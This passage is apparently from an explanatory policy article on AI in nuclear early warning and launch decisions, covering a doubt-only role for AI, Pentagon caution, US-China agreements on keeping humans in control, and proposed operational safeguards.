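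One compromise would be to let AI cast doubt on an alarm but never raise or strengthen one. An error would then make officers slower to believe a real attack, but could not by itself persuade a president to launch. For a country with submarines at sea, doubting a real attack is much less harmful than launching on a false alarm. A country with vulnerable missiles would find the compromise less attractive, since an attacker might try to trick the software into dismissing a real warning.

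### Promises of human control

The Pentagon is moving slowly for now on AI in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that this work is "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the department is continuing with some uses, such as protecting nuclear communications against cyber attack.

Governments have concentrated on the launch decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder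 and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of decision than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control". A president who approves a strike after reading an AI summary is involved, even if nobody has checked the summary. Both understandings are between the United States and China and don't cover Russia, whose forces pose the largest threat to American silos. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that governments have readily disavowed AI launch decisions but have not formally committed to renouncing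 them.

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For early warning, these could include keeping raw sensor data visible to officers, requiring a check that does not depend on the AI, and telling the other side when software has caused a false alarm. A government could adopt the first two on its own, without a treaty or inspections. Perry World House also thinks there is time to negotiate, because armed forces absorb new technology much more slowly than companies develop it.
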